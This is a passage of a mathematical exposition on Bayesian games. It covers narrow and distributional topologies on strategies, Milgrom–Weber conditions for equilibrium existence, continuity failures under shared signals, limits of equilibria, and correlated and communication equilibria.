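One natural distance between two pure strategies is the probability that they prescribe different actions. With this distance, payoffs are continuous in strategies in every Bayesian game with bounded payoffs, even if they are discontinuous in actions. If $|u_i| \le M$ and a player changes her strategy only on a set of types with probability $\varepsilon$, nobody's expected payoff changes by more than $2M\varepsilon$. But any two rows of the table differ at exactly half of the types, and so do any two later digits, so the strategies $s_n$ are all at distance 1/2 from one another. No subsequence converges, and the strategy set is therefore not compact.

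Under a weaker notion of convergence, only averages over sets of types matter. For any measurable set $E$ of types, the share of $E$ on which $s_n$ plays 1 tends to one half. If $E$ is an interval whose endpoints are fractions with denominator $2^k$, the share is exactly one half once $n > k$. Finite unions of such intervals approximate every other measurable set.

No pure strategy $s$ can be the limit in this sense, because it would have to play 1 on half of every set of types. Let $E$ be the set on which $s$ plays 1. Since $s$ plays 1 on all of $E$ but can play 1 on only half of it, $E$ has probability zero. But $s$ must also play 1 on half of $[0,1]$, so $E$ has probability 1/2, a contradiction. The limit is instead the behavioral strategy that tosses a fair coin at every type.

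### The narrow topology

Balder (1988), in *Generalized Equilibrium Results for Games with Incomplete Information*, used a topology of this kind to prove that equilibria in behavioral strategies exist. A sequence of behavioral strategies $\sigma_k$ converges narrowly to $\sigma$ if

$$\int_T \int_A f(t,a)\, \sigma_k(da \mid t)\, p_1(dt) \;\longrightarrow\; \int_T \int_A f(t,a)\, \sigma(da \mid t)\, p_1(dt)$$

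for every test function $f$ that is measurable in the pair $(t,a)$, continuous in $a$, and bounded in absolute value by some integrable function of $t$ alone. Here $T$ and $A$ are one player's type and action sets, and $p_1$ is the distribution of her type. The narrow topology is the weakest topology in which all these averages are continuous functions of the strategy.

With finitely many actions, narrow convergence means that for every action and every measurable set of types, the average probability of the action on that set converges. With a continuum of actions, the test functions must be continuous in $a$. Otherwise, the strategies "always play $1/k$" would not converge to "always play 0", because the function that equals 1 at $a = 0$ and 0 elsewhere has expected value 0 under each of them but 1 under "always play 0".

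To check the digit example against all test functions, write $r_n(t) = 2s_n(t) - 1$, which is $1$ or $-1$. Then

$$f(t, s_n(t)) = \frac{f(t,0) + f(t,1)}{2} + r_n(t)\, \frac{f(t,1) - f(t,0)}{2}.$$

The first term is what the coin gives at type $t$. The integral of the second term tends to zero because $r_n$ averages to zero over any dyadic interval once $n$ is large, and linear combinations of the indicator functions of such intervals approximate every integrable function.

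If the player may choose any number between 0 and 1, the limit of $s_n$ is still the coin, not the constant action 1/2. The test function $f(t,a) = a^2$ has average 1/2 under every $s_n$ and under the coin, but 1/4 under the constant action. A payoff that depends on $a^2$ would show the same difference, so the narrow topology has to distinguish the coin from the constant action.

Balder, in *Lectures on Young Measure Theory and its Applications in Economics*, gives another way to find the limit. For a fixed type $t$, the fraction of the strategies $s_1, \dots, s_N$ that play 1 equals the fraction of ones among the first $N$ binary digits of $t$. By the strong law of large numbers, this fraction tends to 1/2 for almost every $t$. The limiting strategy plays each action with probability equal to its long-run frequency in the sequence at that type. Balder shows that when these frequencies converge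 in this way for every subsequence, the strategies also converge narrowly. The "Young measures" of his title are behavioral strategies under another name. L. C. Young introduced them in the 1930s for problems in the calculus of variations whose best approximate solutions zigzag ever faster.

### Distributional strategies

Milgrom and Weber (1985), in *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information*, had already solved the compactness problem by describing a strategy differently. They wanted to emphasize a model's empirical predictions, and somebody who watched the game many times could record how often each type occurs together with each action. A distributional strategy is such a record, a probability measure $\mu$ on $T \times A$ whose marginal on types is the given type distribution:

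$$\mu(E \times A) = p_1(E) \quad \text{for every measurable set } E \text{ of types.}$$

In the digit example, $T \times A$ consists of two copies of $[0,1]$, one for each action. The distributional strategy of $s_n$ puts its weight on alternating pieces of the two copies. As $n$ grows, the pieces become finer, and in the limit each copy carries weight 1/2, spread evenly.

If $T$ and $A$ are compact metric spaces, the set of distributional strategies is compact. *Equilibrium existence in games with ties* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2023) outlines the short proof. Let $\mu_k \to \mu$ mean that $\int f\, d\mu_k \to \int f\, d\mu$ for every continuous function $f$ on $T \times A$. In this topology, the set of all probability measures on $T \times A$ is compact. A measure $\mu$ in this set is a distributional strategy if its marginal on $T$ is $p_1$, which means that $\int h(t)\, d\mu = \int h(t)\,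 dp_1$ for every continuous function $h$ on $T$. Limits preserve this equation, so the distributional strategies form a closed subset of a compact set and are therefore compact. They also form a convex set, because a weighted average of two measures with marginal $p_1$ has marginal $p_1$.

A behavioral strategy $\sigma$ determines a distributional strategy through

$$\mu(E \times C) = \int_E \sigma(C \mid t)\, p_1(dt),$$

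where $C$ is a set of actions. In the other direction, we recover a behavioral strategy by taking the conditional distribution of the action given the type. The recovered strategy is unique except on a set of types with probability zero, so each distributional strategy corresponds to a whole class of behavioral strategies that agree at almost every type. All members of a class give every player the same expected payoff.

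The two notions of convergence also agree, even though the narrow topology uses test functions that may jump as the type changes, because all distributional strategies have the same marginal on types. Take a test function $h(t)c(a)$ with $h$ bounded and measurable and $c$ continuous. We can find a continuous function $h'$ for which $\int |h - h'|\, dp_1$ is as small as we like. Replacing $h$ by $h'$ changes the average under any strategy by at most $\max|c| \int |h - h'|\, dp_1$, a bound that is the same for every strategy. So if the averages converge for all continuous test functions, they also converge for $h(t)c(a)$. This can fail for measures whose type marginals vary. Point masses at the types $1/k$ converge to a point mass at 0 when the test functions are continuous, but not when the indicator function of type 0 is also allowed.

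As Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean explain, the space of behavioral strategies is not Hausdorff unless we identify strategies that agree at almost every type, because its topology cannot separate them. Once we do, the space lies in a locally convex Hausdorff space, as the Fan–Glicksberg theorem requires. From here on, $S$ denotes the set of behavioral strategies with this identification.

### Compactness without a topology on types

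For behavioral strategies, compactness does not require a topology on types. The proof treats each strategy as a rule that assigns a number to every test function. Let $\Lambda_\sigma(f)$ be the average of $f$ under $\sigma$, which is the double integral in the definition of narrow convergence, and let $\lVert f \rVert = \int \max_a |f(t,a)|\, p_1(dt)$. The map $\Lambda_\sigma$ has the following properties:

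- it is linear in $f$, and $|\Lambda_\sigma(f)| \le \lVert f \rVert$;
- $\Lambda_\sigma(f) \ge 0$ whenever $f \ge 0$;
- $\Lambda_\sigma(f) = \int h\, dp_1$ if $f(t,a) = h(t)$ does not depend on the action.

Let $K$ be the set of all maps $\Lambda$ with these properties, whether or not they come from a strategy. Each member of $K$ assigns to every $f$ a number in the interval $[-\lVert f \rVert, \lVert f \rVert]$. The product of these intervals is compact by Tychonoff's theorem. Limits preserve each property, so $K$ is a closed subset of the product and hence compact. Averages also preserve each property, so $K$ is convex.

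We still have to show that every $\Lambda$ in $K$ comes from a strategy. Fix a continuous function $c$ on $A$. The map $h \mapsto \Lambda(hc)$ is a bounded linear functional on the integrable functions of type, so it has the form $\int h(t)\, \varphi_c(t)\, p_1(dt)$ for some bounded function $\varphi_c$. If there are finitely many actions and $c$ equals 1 at action $a$ and 0 elsewhere, then $\varphi_c(t)$ is the probability of $a$ at type $t$. The properties of $\Lambda$ ensure that these probabilities are nonnegative and sum to 1 for almost every $t$.

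If $A$ is an infinite compact metric space, we choose a countable dense set of continuous functions $c$. For almost every $t$, the map $c \mapsto \varphi_c(t)$ is linear and nonnegative on nonnegative functions, and it sends the constant 1 to 1. The Riesz representation theorem therefore gives a probability measure $\sigma(\cdot \mid t)$ on $A$ under which the average of $c$ is $\varphi_c(t)$. So $\Lambda$ and $\Lambda_\sigma$ agree on products $h(t)c(a)$. Sums of such products approximate every test function, so the two maps agree everywhere.

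This makes $S$ a compact convex set for any type distribution. In general, we need nets instead of sequences to describe its topology. But Stinchcombe (2011), in *Correlated equilibrium existence for infinite games with type-dependent strategies*, credits Kevin Cotter with a proof that $S$ is metrizable if countably many sets generate the measurable sets of types. Real-valued types satisfy this condition.

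### How a shared signal breaks continuity

If payoffs are continuous in actions, a player's expected payoff is narrowly continuous in her own strategy. This is because, with the other players' strategies fixed, her interim payoff $V_1(a_1, t_1, \sigma_{-1})$ is a test function, and her expected payoff is its average under $\sigma_1$. Since $S$ is compact, every $B(s)$ is therefore nonempty, and it is convex because her expected payoff is linear in her own strategy. The only hypothesis of the fixed-point theorem that might fail is that $B$ has a closed graph.

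We derived the closed graph from joint continuity, which means that payoffs are continuous when several players' strategies change at once. Suppose two players see the same signal, uniform on $[0,1]$. Each chooses 0 or 1, and both get 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. If both play $s_n$, they always match, so each gets 1 for every $n$. In the limit each tosses a separate coin, so they match only half the time. Their expected payoff drops to 1/2 at the limit, so joint continuity fails.

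If the signals are independent, the $n$-th digits of two signals agree with probability 1/2 for every $n$, as do two coins, so the payoff is constant along the sequence and continuous at the limit. The strategies and the way they converge are the same in both cases, and only the joint distribution of the types differs.

With the common signal, the payoff is still continuous in each strategy separately and jumps only when both strategies change together. If player 2 plays $s_5$ while player 1 plays $s_n$ for increasing $n$, they match half the time once $n > 5$, and also at the limit.

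In this game the two coin tosses are an equilibrium, because each player is indifferent. Stinchcombe uses a version, credited to Milgrom and Weber and to Cotter, in which they are not an equilibrium. The players get 10 each if both go left, 2 each if both go right, and 0 if they go to different sides. They see a common uniform signal and go left or right according to its $n$-th digit. Each $s_n$ is a best response to itself, since going where the other goes is always optimal. When both play $s_n$, each gets 6 on average. At the limit each gets 3 on average, and either could get 5 by always going left. So the pairs $(s_n, s_n)$ belong to the graph of $B$, but their limit does not.

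The correlation between the actions is lost in the limit. The joint distribution of the signal and both actions also converges, and in its limit the players toss one coin together, so they still coordinate and still get 6. But players who randomize independently given their types cannot produce this limit distribution. Stinchcombe studies correlated equilibrium, which allows a device to recommend actions to the players. His proof that such equilibria exist has to restore the lost coordination without revealing any player's private information.

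### Milgrom and Weber's two conditions

Kim and Yannelis (1997) recall in *Existence of Equilibrium in Bayesian Games with Infinitely Many Players* that Milgrom and Weber introduced their conditions because Nash's usual fixed-point argument does not carry over to Bayesian games under standard assumptions.

1. Equicontinuous payoffs. For every player $i$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a set $E$ of type profiles with $p(E) > 1 - \varepsilon$ such that the functions $u_i(\cdot, t)$ with $t \in E$ are equicontinuous. That is, for every $\eta > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$ such that moving the action profile by less than $\delta$ changes $u_i(a,t)$ by less than $\eta$, for all $t$ in $E$ at once.
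2. Absolute continuity of information. Every set of type profiles that has probability zero under the product $p_1 \otimes \cdots \otimes p_n$ of the marginals also has probability zero under the prior $p$.

Milgrom and Weber proved that a game satisfying both conditions has an equilibrium in distributional strategies. The same paper contains theorems on pure-strategy equilibria and on how the set of equilibria varies with the game's parameters.

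The first condition holds whenever $u_i$ is measurable and $u_i(\cdot, t)$ is continuous for each $t$. To see this, let $w_k(t)$ be the largest change in $u_i(\cdot, t)$ between action profiles at most $1/k$ apart. The set of action profiles is compact, so $w_k(t)$ tends to zero for each $t$. By Egorov's theorem, the convergence is uniform on a set of type profiles with probability above $1 - \varepsilon$, so the functions $u_i(\cdot, t)$ with $t$ in that set are equicontinuous. For example, let $u_1(a,t) = \sin(a_1/t_1)$, with actions between 0 and 1 and types uniform on $(0,1]$. The payoff oscillates faster in the action as $t_1$ approaches zero, so no single $\delta$ works for all types. But for types above $\varepsilon$ the slope is at most $1/\varepsilon$, and the remaining types have probability $\varepsilon$.

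The condition therefore allows payoffs to jump as types change, but not as actions change. Every game with finite action sets satisfies it, but an auction in which a slightly higher bid can win the object does not.

### How a density restores continuity

By the Radon–Nikodym theorem, absolute continuity means that the prior has a density $g$ with respect to the product of its marginals. Expected payoffs then take the form

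$$U_i(\sigma) = \int_T \int_A u_i(a,t)\, g(t)\; \sigma_1(da_1 \mid t_1) \cdots \sigma_n(da_n \mid t_n)\; p_1(dt_1) \cdots p_n(dt_n),$$

where $T$ and $A$ now stand for the sets of type and action profiles. This is the expected payoff in a different game, in which types are independent and player $i$'s payoff is $u_i(a,t)\,g(t)$. The density moves all the correlation out of the types and into the payoffs, where it does no harm.

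To prove that $U_i$ is continuous, start with a payoff that is a product of one factor for each player. If $u_i(a,t)\,g(t) = \prod_j h_j(t_j)\, c_j(a_j)$, with each $h_j$ bounded and measurable and each $c_j$ continuous, then

$$U_i(\sigma) = \prod_{j=1}^n \int_{T_j} \int_{A_j} h_j(t_j)\, c_j(a_j)\, \sigma_j(da_j \mid t_j)\, p_j(dt_j).$$

Each factor is the average of a test function under one player's strategy, so each factor is continuous, and so is their product. The integral splits into these factors only because the types in the new game are independent. With a shared signal, every factor would depend on the same $t$, so we could not integrate them separately.

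Finite sums of such products are continuous for the same reason. These sums approximate the general case. If $|u_i| \le M$, then $|u_i\, g| \le M g$, which is integrable, so for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a finite sum $w$ of products with

$$\int_T \max_a \bigl| u_i(a,t)\, g(t) - w(a,t) \bigr|\; p_1(dt_1) \cdots p_n(dt_n) < \varepsilon.$$

Replacing $u_i\, g$ by $w$ changes the expected payoff by less than $\varepsilon$, whatever strategies the players use. So $U_i$ is a uniform limit of continuous functions, and hence jointly continuous in the strategies. Balder's 1988 paper contains a general theorem of this kind on the convergence of products of strategies.

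Adding a little noise to the matching game shows the effect of a density. Player 1's signal $t_1$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, and player 2 sees $t_2 = t_1 + e$, where the error $e$ is independent of $t_1$ and uniform between $-1/1024$ and $1/1024$. Values of $t_2$ that pass one end of the interval re-enter at the other, so $t_2$ is uniform too. The density $g$ is 512 for pairs of signals within $1/1024$ of each other and 0 elsewhere.

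An error of size $|e|$ changes the $n$-th digit with probability $2^n |e|$ as long as $|e| \le 2^{-n}$. The average size of the error is 1/2048, so if both players use the first digit, they match with probability $1 - 1/1024$. With the ninth digit they match with probability 3/4, and with the tenth with probability 1/2. For every later digit, the error ranges evenly over complete cycles of the digit, so the probability stays at exactly 1/2. Two independent coins also match with probability 1/2, so the matching probability does not jump at the limit. The noise stops the players from coordinating on arbitrarily fine patterns, though they can still coordinate on any pattern coarser than the noise.

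### Which information structures satisfy the condition

Independent types satisfy the condition with $g = 1$. Types drawn from finite or countable sets also satisfy it, however strongly they are correlated, because the density is $g(t) = p(t)/\prod_j p_j(t_j)$ wherever the denominator is positive. The joint normal prior with equal variances satisfies it as well.

The common uniform signal does not satisfy the condition, because all the pairs $(t,t)$ lie on the diagonal of the unit square, which has area zero but probability 1 under the prior. The condition also fails if the players share a signal only some of the time. Suppose that player 2's signal equals player 1's with probability 1/2 and is otherwise an independent draw, and that neither player can tell which has happened. If both play the $n$-th digit, they match with probability $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac34$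 for every $n$, but under the limit strategies they match with probability only 1/2.

Economic models often include information that this condition excludes. Stinchcombe gives the example of a market in which firms choose quantities. Each firm knows its own costs and has some information about demand, but the firms are also likely to observe the same input prices and share the same technical knowledge. If these common components vary continuously, the prior has no density, and Stinchcombe describes whether such markets have an equilibrium as an open question. The condition holds if everything the firms observe takes only countably many values, such as prices rounded to the nearest cent. Kim and Yannelis accordingly assume that each player's information is a finite or countable partition of the possible states of the world.

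The companion paper, *Balance and discontinuities in infinite games with type-dependent strategies* (Stinchcombe, 2011), examines how common such cases are. According to Stinchcombe's summary, the known sufficient conditions for existence fail for almost all information structures, in a precise sense. If two players can both infer the value of a continuously distributed variable, expected payoffs are not jointly continuous for typical payoff functions. Adding ideal points to the strategy sets does not remove these discontinuities.

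An equilibrium can exist even when the prior has no density. Suppose that in the lamp game both neighbours have the same cost $t$, uniform on $[0,1]$, and both see it. The prior is concentrated on the diagonal, so it has no density, but we can treat each value of $t$ as a separate game with known payoffs. If each neighbour contributes with probability $1 - t$, then contributing and waiting both give the other $1 - t$, so this is a symmetric equilibrium. This method works when the players share all their information, but not for the players who have only a chance of sharing a signal, because they cannot tell from any public event which game they are in. Some payoff structures also make the density unnecessary. Stinchcombe reports that a study of zero-sum games did without it, and that Reny did so for a class of games with monotone best responses.

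### The existence theorem

We now have all the parts of the proof for infinitely many types:

> Consider a symmetric Bayesian game with finitely many players and a compact metric action set. Suppose that payoffs are bounded, jointly measurable in types and actions, and continuous in actions for each type profile. If the prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the product of its marginals, then the game has a symmetric equilibrium in behavioral strategies.

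By symmetry, the players have the same type set and the same type distribution $p_1$. The narrow topology and the identification of strategies that agree almost everywhere both depend on $p_1$, so all players share one strategy set $S$ with one topology. This set is a compact convex subset of a locally convex Hausdorff space.

The density makes $U_1$ continuous, so the payoff $U(r,s) = U_1(r, s, \dots, s)$ is continuous on $S \times S$. It is also linear in $r$, so each $B(s)$ is convex. The general theorem for symmetric games, which applies Fan–Glicksberg to $B$, therefore gives a symmetric equilibrium $(s^*, \dots, s^*)$. If $S$ is not metrizable, the proof that $B$ has a closed graph uses nets instead of sequences. Here $s^*$ is a class of strategies that agree at almost every type, and any member of the class gives a symmetric equilibrium.

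The theorem also covers asymmetric games, through the construction that assigns the $n$ roles at random. The roles are correlated, but the prior still has a density, which equals $\frac{n^n}{n!}\, g(t)$ when all the roles differ and 0 when two people have the same role. So if the original game satisfies the hypotheses, the new game does too, and the original game therefore has an equilibrium. Applying Fan–Glicksberg to Nash's correspondence on profiles also proves this directly.

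In this form, the theorem relies on Balder's improvements to Milgrom and Weber's result. Milgrom and Weber worked with types in a metric space, but Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean point out that Balder allows any measurable type space and requires only that payoffs be measurable in types and actions and continuous in actions. A type can therefore be a medical record or a history of past prices, with no need to define a distance between types. In later papers, Balder extended the result to more general action sets and to countably many players, and he and Aldo Rustichini extended it to uncountably many. But Stinchcombe observes that Balder's 1988 theorem generalizes essentially every aspect of Milgrom and Weber's games except the density condition.

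## Compactness of the set of equilibria and limits of equilibria

A fixed-point theorem shows that a symmetric equilibrium exists, but not how many there are. The closed graph of $B$ gives some information about the set of all symmetric equilibrium strategies, $E = \{s \in S : s \in B(s)\}$.

> If $S$ is compact and $U$ is continuous on $S \times S$, then $E$ is compact.

To prove this, take equilibrium strategies $s_k$ that converge to some $s$ in $S$. Each pair $(s_k, s_k)$ belongs to the graph of $B$, and the pairs converge to $(s,s)$. The graph is closed, so $s \in B(s)$. Hence $E$ is a closed subset of the compact set $S$, so it is compact. (If $S$ is not metrizable, the same proof works with nets.) The proof does not use convexity, so $E$ is compact even in games where Kakutani's theorem does not apply, though $E$ may then be empty.

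With a continuum of types, convergence here means narrow convergence, so a sequence of pure equilibria can have a mixed limit. In the matching game with independent signals, both players can follow the $n$-th binary digit of their signals, and this is a symmetric equilibrium for every $n$. As $n$ grows, these pure equilibria converge to a mixed equilibrium in which every type flips a fair coin. So the set of pure symmetric equilibria need not be compact.

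### Best and worst equilibria

The set of symmetric equilibria is nonempty and compact, so any continuous function on it has a maximum and a minimum. Total welfare, $n\,U(s,s)$, is continuous in $s$, so there are symmetric equilibria with the highest and lowest welfare. The same is true of any other continuous criterion, such as the probability that a player takes a particular action.

Both the compactness and this conclusion can fail if the prior has no density. In the common-signal game with payoffs 10 and 2, the digit strategies are symmetric equilibria that come arbitrarily close to the fair coin, which is not an equilibrium, so no symmetric equilibrium is closest to the coin.

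### An investment game

A compact set of equilibria need not be convex, and it can contain more than one equilibrium. Suppose two firms each decide whether to invest. Investing pays $\theta - 1 + q$, where $\theta$ measures how profitable the investment is and $q$ is the probability that the other firm invests. Not investing pays 0. Both firms know $\theta$.

A firm prefers to invest if $q > 1 - \theta$, prefers not to if $q < 1 - \theta$, and is indifferent if the two are equal. The symmetric equilibrium values of $q$ are therefore

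$$E(\theta) = \begin{cases} \{0\} & \text{if } \theta < 0, \\ \{0, 1\} & \text{if } \theta = 0, \\ \{0,\, 1-\theta,\, 1\} & \text{if } 0 < \theta < 1, \\ \{0, 1\} & \text{if } \theta = 1, \\ \{1\} & \text{if } \theta > 1. \end{cases}$$

In the drawing, the horizontal axis is $\theta$ and the vertical axis is $q$.

```
 1.0 |          ###############################
 0.8 |              #
 0.6 |                  #
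 0.4 |                      #
 0.2 |                          #
 0.0 |###############################
     +-----------------------------------------
     -0.5       0        0.5        1        1.5
```

When $\theta = 1/2$, the equilibria are 0, 1/2 and 1. The average of the first two, 1/4, is not an equilibrium, because the only best response to it is not to invest. Each set $B(s)$ is convex, but $E$ need not be, because its elements are best responses to different strategies.

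Symmetric two-player zero-sum games are an exception. In these games, $s$ is an equilibrium strategy exactly when $U(s,r) \ge 0$ for every $r$. These inequalities are linear in $s$, so averages of equilibrium strategies are also equilibrium strategies.

### When the game changes

The closed-graph argument also works when the game itself varies. Suppose that a parameter $\theta$ ranges over a metric space, that all the games have the same compact strategy set $S$, and that the payoff $U_\theta(r,s)$ is jointly continuous in $\theta$, $r$ and $s$. Let $\theta_k \to \theta$, and let $s_k \in E(\theta_k)$ converge to $s$. For every $r$ in $S$,

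$$U_{\theta_k}(s_k, s_k) \ge U_{\theta_k}(r, s_k), \quad\text{and in the limit}\quad U_\theta(s,s) \ge U_\theta(r,s).$$

So $s \in E(\theta)$. The correspondence $E$ has a closed graph, and since $S$ is compact, it is upper hemicontinuous.

For Bayesian games, a result of this kind is one of the four main theorems in *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information*. Einy, Haimanko and Tumendemberel (2009), in *Continuity of the value and optimal strategies when common priors change*, summarize it as upper hemicontinuity of the equilibrium set when the prior is sufficiently "spread-out" over the product of the type sets. We can obtain one version from the density formula for expected payoffs. Suppose that every prior in the family has a density $g_\theta$ with respect to one fixed product measure $m$, and that for each player

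$$\int_T \max_a \bigl| u_{\theta_k}(a,t)\,g_{\theta_k}(t) - u_\theta(a,t)\,g_\theta(t) \bigr|\; m(dt) \;\longrightarrow\; 0$$

whenever $\theta_k \to \theta$. This integral bounds the change in the player's expected payoff, whatever strategies the players use. Expected payoffs are therefore jointly continuous in the parameter and the strategies, even if payoffs and beliefs change together.

Upper hemicontinuity means that every equilibrium of a slightly different game lies close to some equilibrium of the original game. At $\theta = 0$ the investment game has the equilibria 0 and 1. If $\theta$ rises a little, a third equilibrium appears near 1, at $1 - \theta$. But if $\theta$ falls by any amount, there is no longer an equilibrium at or near 1. So $E$ is not lower hemicontinuous, which means that an equilibrium of the limit game need not be a limit of equilibria of nearby games.

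As a result, the best and worst equilibria can change abruptly. In the investment game, the worst symmetric equilibrium pays each firm 0 for $\theta$ up to 1, but when $\theta$ is just above 1, the only equilibrium pays more than 1. If a game has only one symmetric equilibrium, however, the equilibria of nearby games converge to it by upper hemicontinuity. In the job game, for example, changing the high cost from 0.4 to a nearby value $c$ changes the high-cost type's probability of acting from 0.2 to $1 - 2c$.

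### Approximate equilibria and rare types

When a small change in the game eliminates an equilibrium, the old strategies still form an approximate equilibrium. At $\theta = -0.01$, if both firms invest, each can gain only 0.01 by deviating. Einy and colleagues bound this gain for changes in the prior. Let $d$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that two priors assign to the same event. If payoffs lie between $-M$ and $M$, replacing one prior with the other changes any expected payoff by at most $2Md$. A player's payoff from her equilibrium strategy can therefore fall by at most $2Md$, and her payoff from a deviation can rise by at most $2Md$, so she can gain at most $4Md$ by deviating under the new prior.

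This bound applies to average payoffs before players learn their types. A player who could gain $\varepsilon$ on average might gain as much as $\varepsilon/\pi$ at a type that has probability $\pi$. Einy and colleagues therefore distinguish ex ante from interim approximate equilibria, though exact ex ante and interim equilibria coincide in their setting.

An adaptation of Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game (1989) shows how large the difference can be. In the investment game, let $\theta$ be 0.4 in a good state and $-1$ in a bad state, where the two states are equally likely. Only firm 1 observes the state. If the state is good, firm 1's computer sends a message to firm 2's computer, and the two computers automatically acknowledge each other's messages until one is lost. Each message is lost with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Each firm sees only how many messages its own computer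 has sent.

If both firms knew that the state was good, and knew that they both knew, and so on, it would be an equilibrium for both to invest. But with this message system, neither firm ever invests in equilibrium:

1. Firm 1 does not invest in the bad state, because investing then pays at most $-1$.
2. If firm 2 receives no message, it considers the bad state more likely than the good one, so it does not invest.
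3. If firm 1 has sent one message and received no reply, then either its message was lost or the reply was. The first has probability $1/(2-\varepsilon)$, which is more than 1/2, and in that case firm 2 does not invest. So $q$ is below 1/2. Investing would require $q \ge 0.6$, so firm 1 does not invest.
4. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages.

Suppose instead that each firm invests whenever it knows that the state is good. The only type that makes a mistake is firm 1 when it has received no reply. This type loses about 0.1 by investing, but its probability is only about $\varepsilon$, so the average loss is about $\varepsilon/10$. The strategies are therefore an approximate ex ante equilibrium but not an approximate interim equilibrium.

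Bergemann, Morris and Veiel (2024), in *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures*, identify the weakest notion of closeness that rules out such surprises for games with finitely many actions and payoff-relevant states. They count two information structures as close if, with high probability, the players have approximate common knowledge that their beliefs are close. This means that everyone assigns high probability to the beliefs being close, everyone assigns high probability to everyone doing so, and so on without end. In the message game, no number of messages makes the good state approximate common knowledge. The equilibrium concept in their theorem allows some correlation between players' actions.

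### Approximating a game by finite games

People often replace a continuum of types or actions by a finite grid and compute an equilibrium of the finite game. With continuous payoffs, limits of such equilibria are equilibria of the original game. To prove this, let $S_k$ be the set of strategies in the $k$-th approximation, and suppose that every $r$ in $S$ is a limit of strategies $r_k$ in $S_k$. If $s_k$ is a symmetric equilibrium of the $k$-th game and $s_k \to s$, then

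$$U(s_k, s_k) \ge U(r_k, s_k) \quad\text{for every } k, \quad\text{so}\quad U(s,s) \ge U(r,s).$$

For example, we can divide the type interval into $k$ pieces and tell each player only which piece contains her type. Her strategies are then constant on each piece. As the pieces shrink, such strategies can approximate any behavioral strategy.

Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Convergence of Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in Infinite Bayesian Games under Discretization*, study a similar scheme for two players with types between 0 and 1 and finitely many actions. They assume payoffs and the joint density are continuous in types, and keep only the values at the grid points $1/n, 2/n, \dots, 1$. They prove that some subsequence of the finite games' equilibria converges to an equilibrium of the original game, though different subsequences may converge to different equilibria.

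They point out that the theorem gives no guarantee for any particular grid, so their algorithm refines the grid until a direct check confirms an approximate equilibrium. But their assumptions do imply a bound. Let $\delta_n$ be the largest change in the product of payoff and density when each type moves by at most $1/n$. For any strategies, expected payoffs in the finite and original games differ by at most $\delta_n$. So if an equilibrium of the finite game is extended to be constant between grid points, no player can gain more than $2\delta_n$ by deviating in the original game. If the product changes at a rate of at most $L$, the bound is $2L/n$. This doesn't bound the distance to an exact equilibrium.

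A grid can miss equilibria because $E$ is not lower hemicontinuous. If rounding turns $\theta = 0$ into a slightly negative number in every finite version of the investment game, the computed equilibria never include 1.

If payoffs are discontinuous, the computed equilibria may converge to a strategy that is not an equilibrium. Consider the game with left, right and numbers, in the version where naming 1 gives a payoff of 0. On a grid of multiples of $1/m$, both players naming $(m-1)/m$ is a symmetric equilibrium. As the grid becomes finer, these strategies converge to naming 1, but the full game has no symmetric equilibrium. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) notes that some auction models likewise have equilibria when discretized but none in the continuous game.

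### Why limits can be correlated

Even when payoffs are continuous in actions, the limit of a sequence of equilibria may not be an equilibrium if players share a continuously distributed signal. Players can use the shared signal to coordinate their actions, as in the digit strategies. The limit of the joint distribution of types and actions preserves this coordination, but taking the limit of each player's strategy separately loses it. If the prior has a density, the two limits describe the same behavior.

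In 1991, Cotter tried to use such limits to prove that every game with continuous payoffs has a correlated equilibrium. In his version, a device recommends to each player a plan with an action for every type, and no player gains by deviating. According to Stinchcombe, Cotter divided the type sets into finitely many pieces, refined the division, and took a limit of the resulting devices. This limit may be only finitely additive, so he replaced it with the nearest ordinary probability.

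Stinchcombe's counterexample is the common-signal game with payoffs 10 and 2. The $n$-th device always recommends the $n$-th digit strategy to both players. These plans come arbitrarily close to tossing a fair coin at every type, so the nearest ordinary probability puts probability 1 on that plan. But a device that always makes the same recommendation gives a correlated equilibrium only if the recommended profile is an equilibrium, and it is not an equilibrium for the players to toss separate coins.

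Stinchcombe's proof preserves the details that the limit loses by giving each player an extra signal that records which piece of an infinitely fine partition contains her type. He constructs the partition with infinitesimals and shows that the extra signals add no information about anyone's type. The expanded game has an equilibrium, and he then uses a lemma to replace the extra signals with a single random number that all players see and that is independent of their types.

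That replacement is not always possible. Suppose that both players get 2 if both go left, 1 if both go right, and 0 otherwise. As in an earlier example, their signals are equal with probability 1/2 and otherwise independent, so players who both follow the $n$-th digit match with probability 3/4. When the digit prescribes right, going right has an expected payoff of 3/4 and going left has 1/2, so the digit strategy is a symmetric equilibrium. Its overall expected payoff is 9/8. In the limit of the joint distributions, the players follow the same coin toss when their signals are equal and separate tosses when they differ.

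No public random number $x$ that is independent of the signals can produce this behavior. Equal signals always lead to equal actions, so for each $x$ both players would have to use the same pure strategy. At two different signals, the actions would have to be independent, with left and right equally likely. As $x$ varies, the share of any set of signals at which the players go left would then have mean 1/2 and variance zero. So for almost every $x$, the strategy would choose left on half of every set of signals, which is impossible for a pure strategy.

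This example contradicts Stinchcombe's lemma. Each player's coin is fair whatever the two signals are, so a player learns nothing about the signals from it. Following the coin is an equilibrium of the expanded game. The last step of his existence proof therefore needs a different argument.

*Equilibria in infinite games of incomplete information* (Carbonell-Nicolau, 2021) uses a broader concept, communication equilibrium, in which players report their types to a mediator, who recommends actions, and no player gains by lying or disobeying. In the example, the mediator tosses one coin if the two reports are equal and separate coins if they differ. If a player lies about her signal, the mediator almost certainly tosses separate coins, and she can then get an average payoff of at most 1 instead of 9/8.

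Carbonell-Nicolau proves that if the type and action sets are compact metric spaces and payoffs are continuous in actions, we can choose finite approximations of the game so that limits of their Bayesian equilibria are communication equilibria. His notion of convergence must also control what happens after a player misreports her type, and equilibria need not converge in this stronger sense. He leaves open whether every game in this class has a communication equilibrium.

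### Computing an equilibrium

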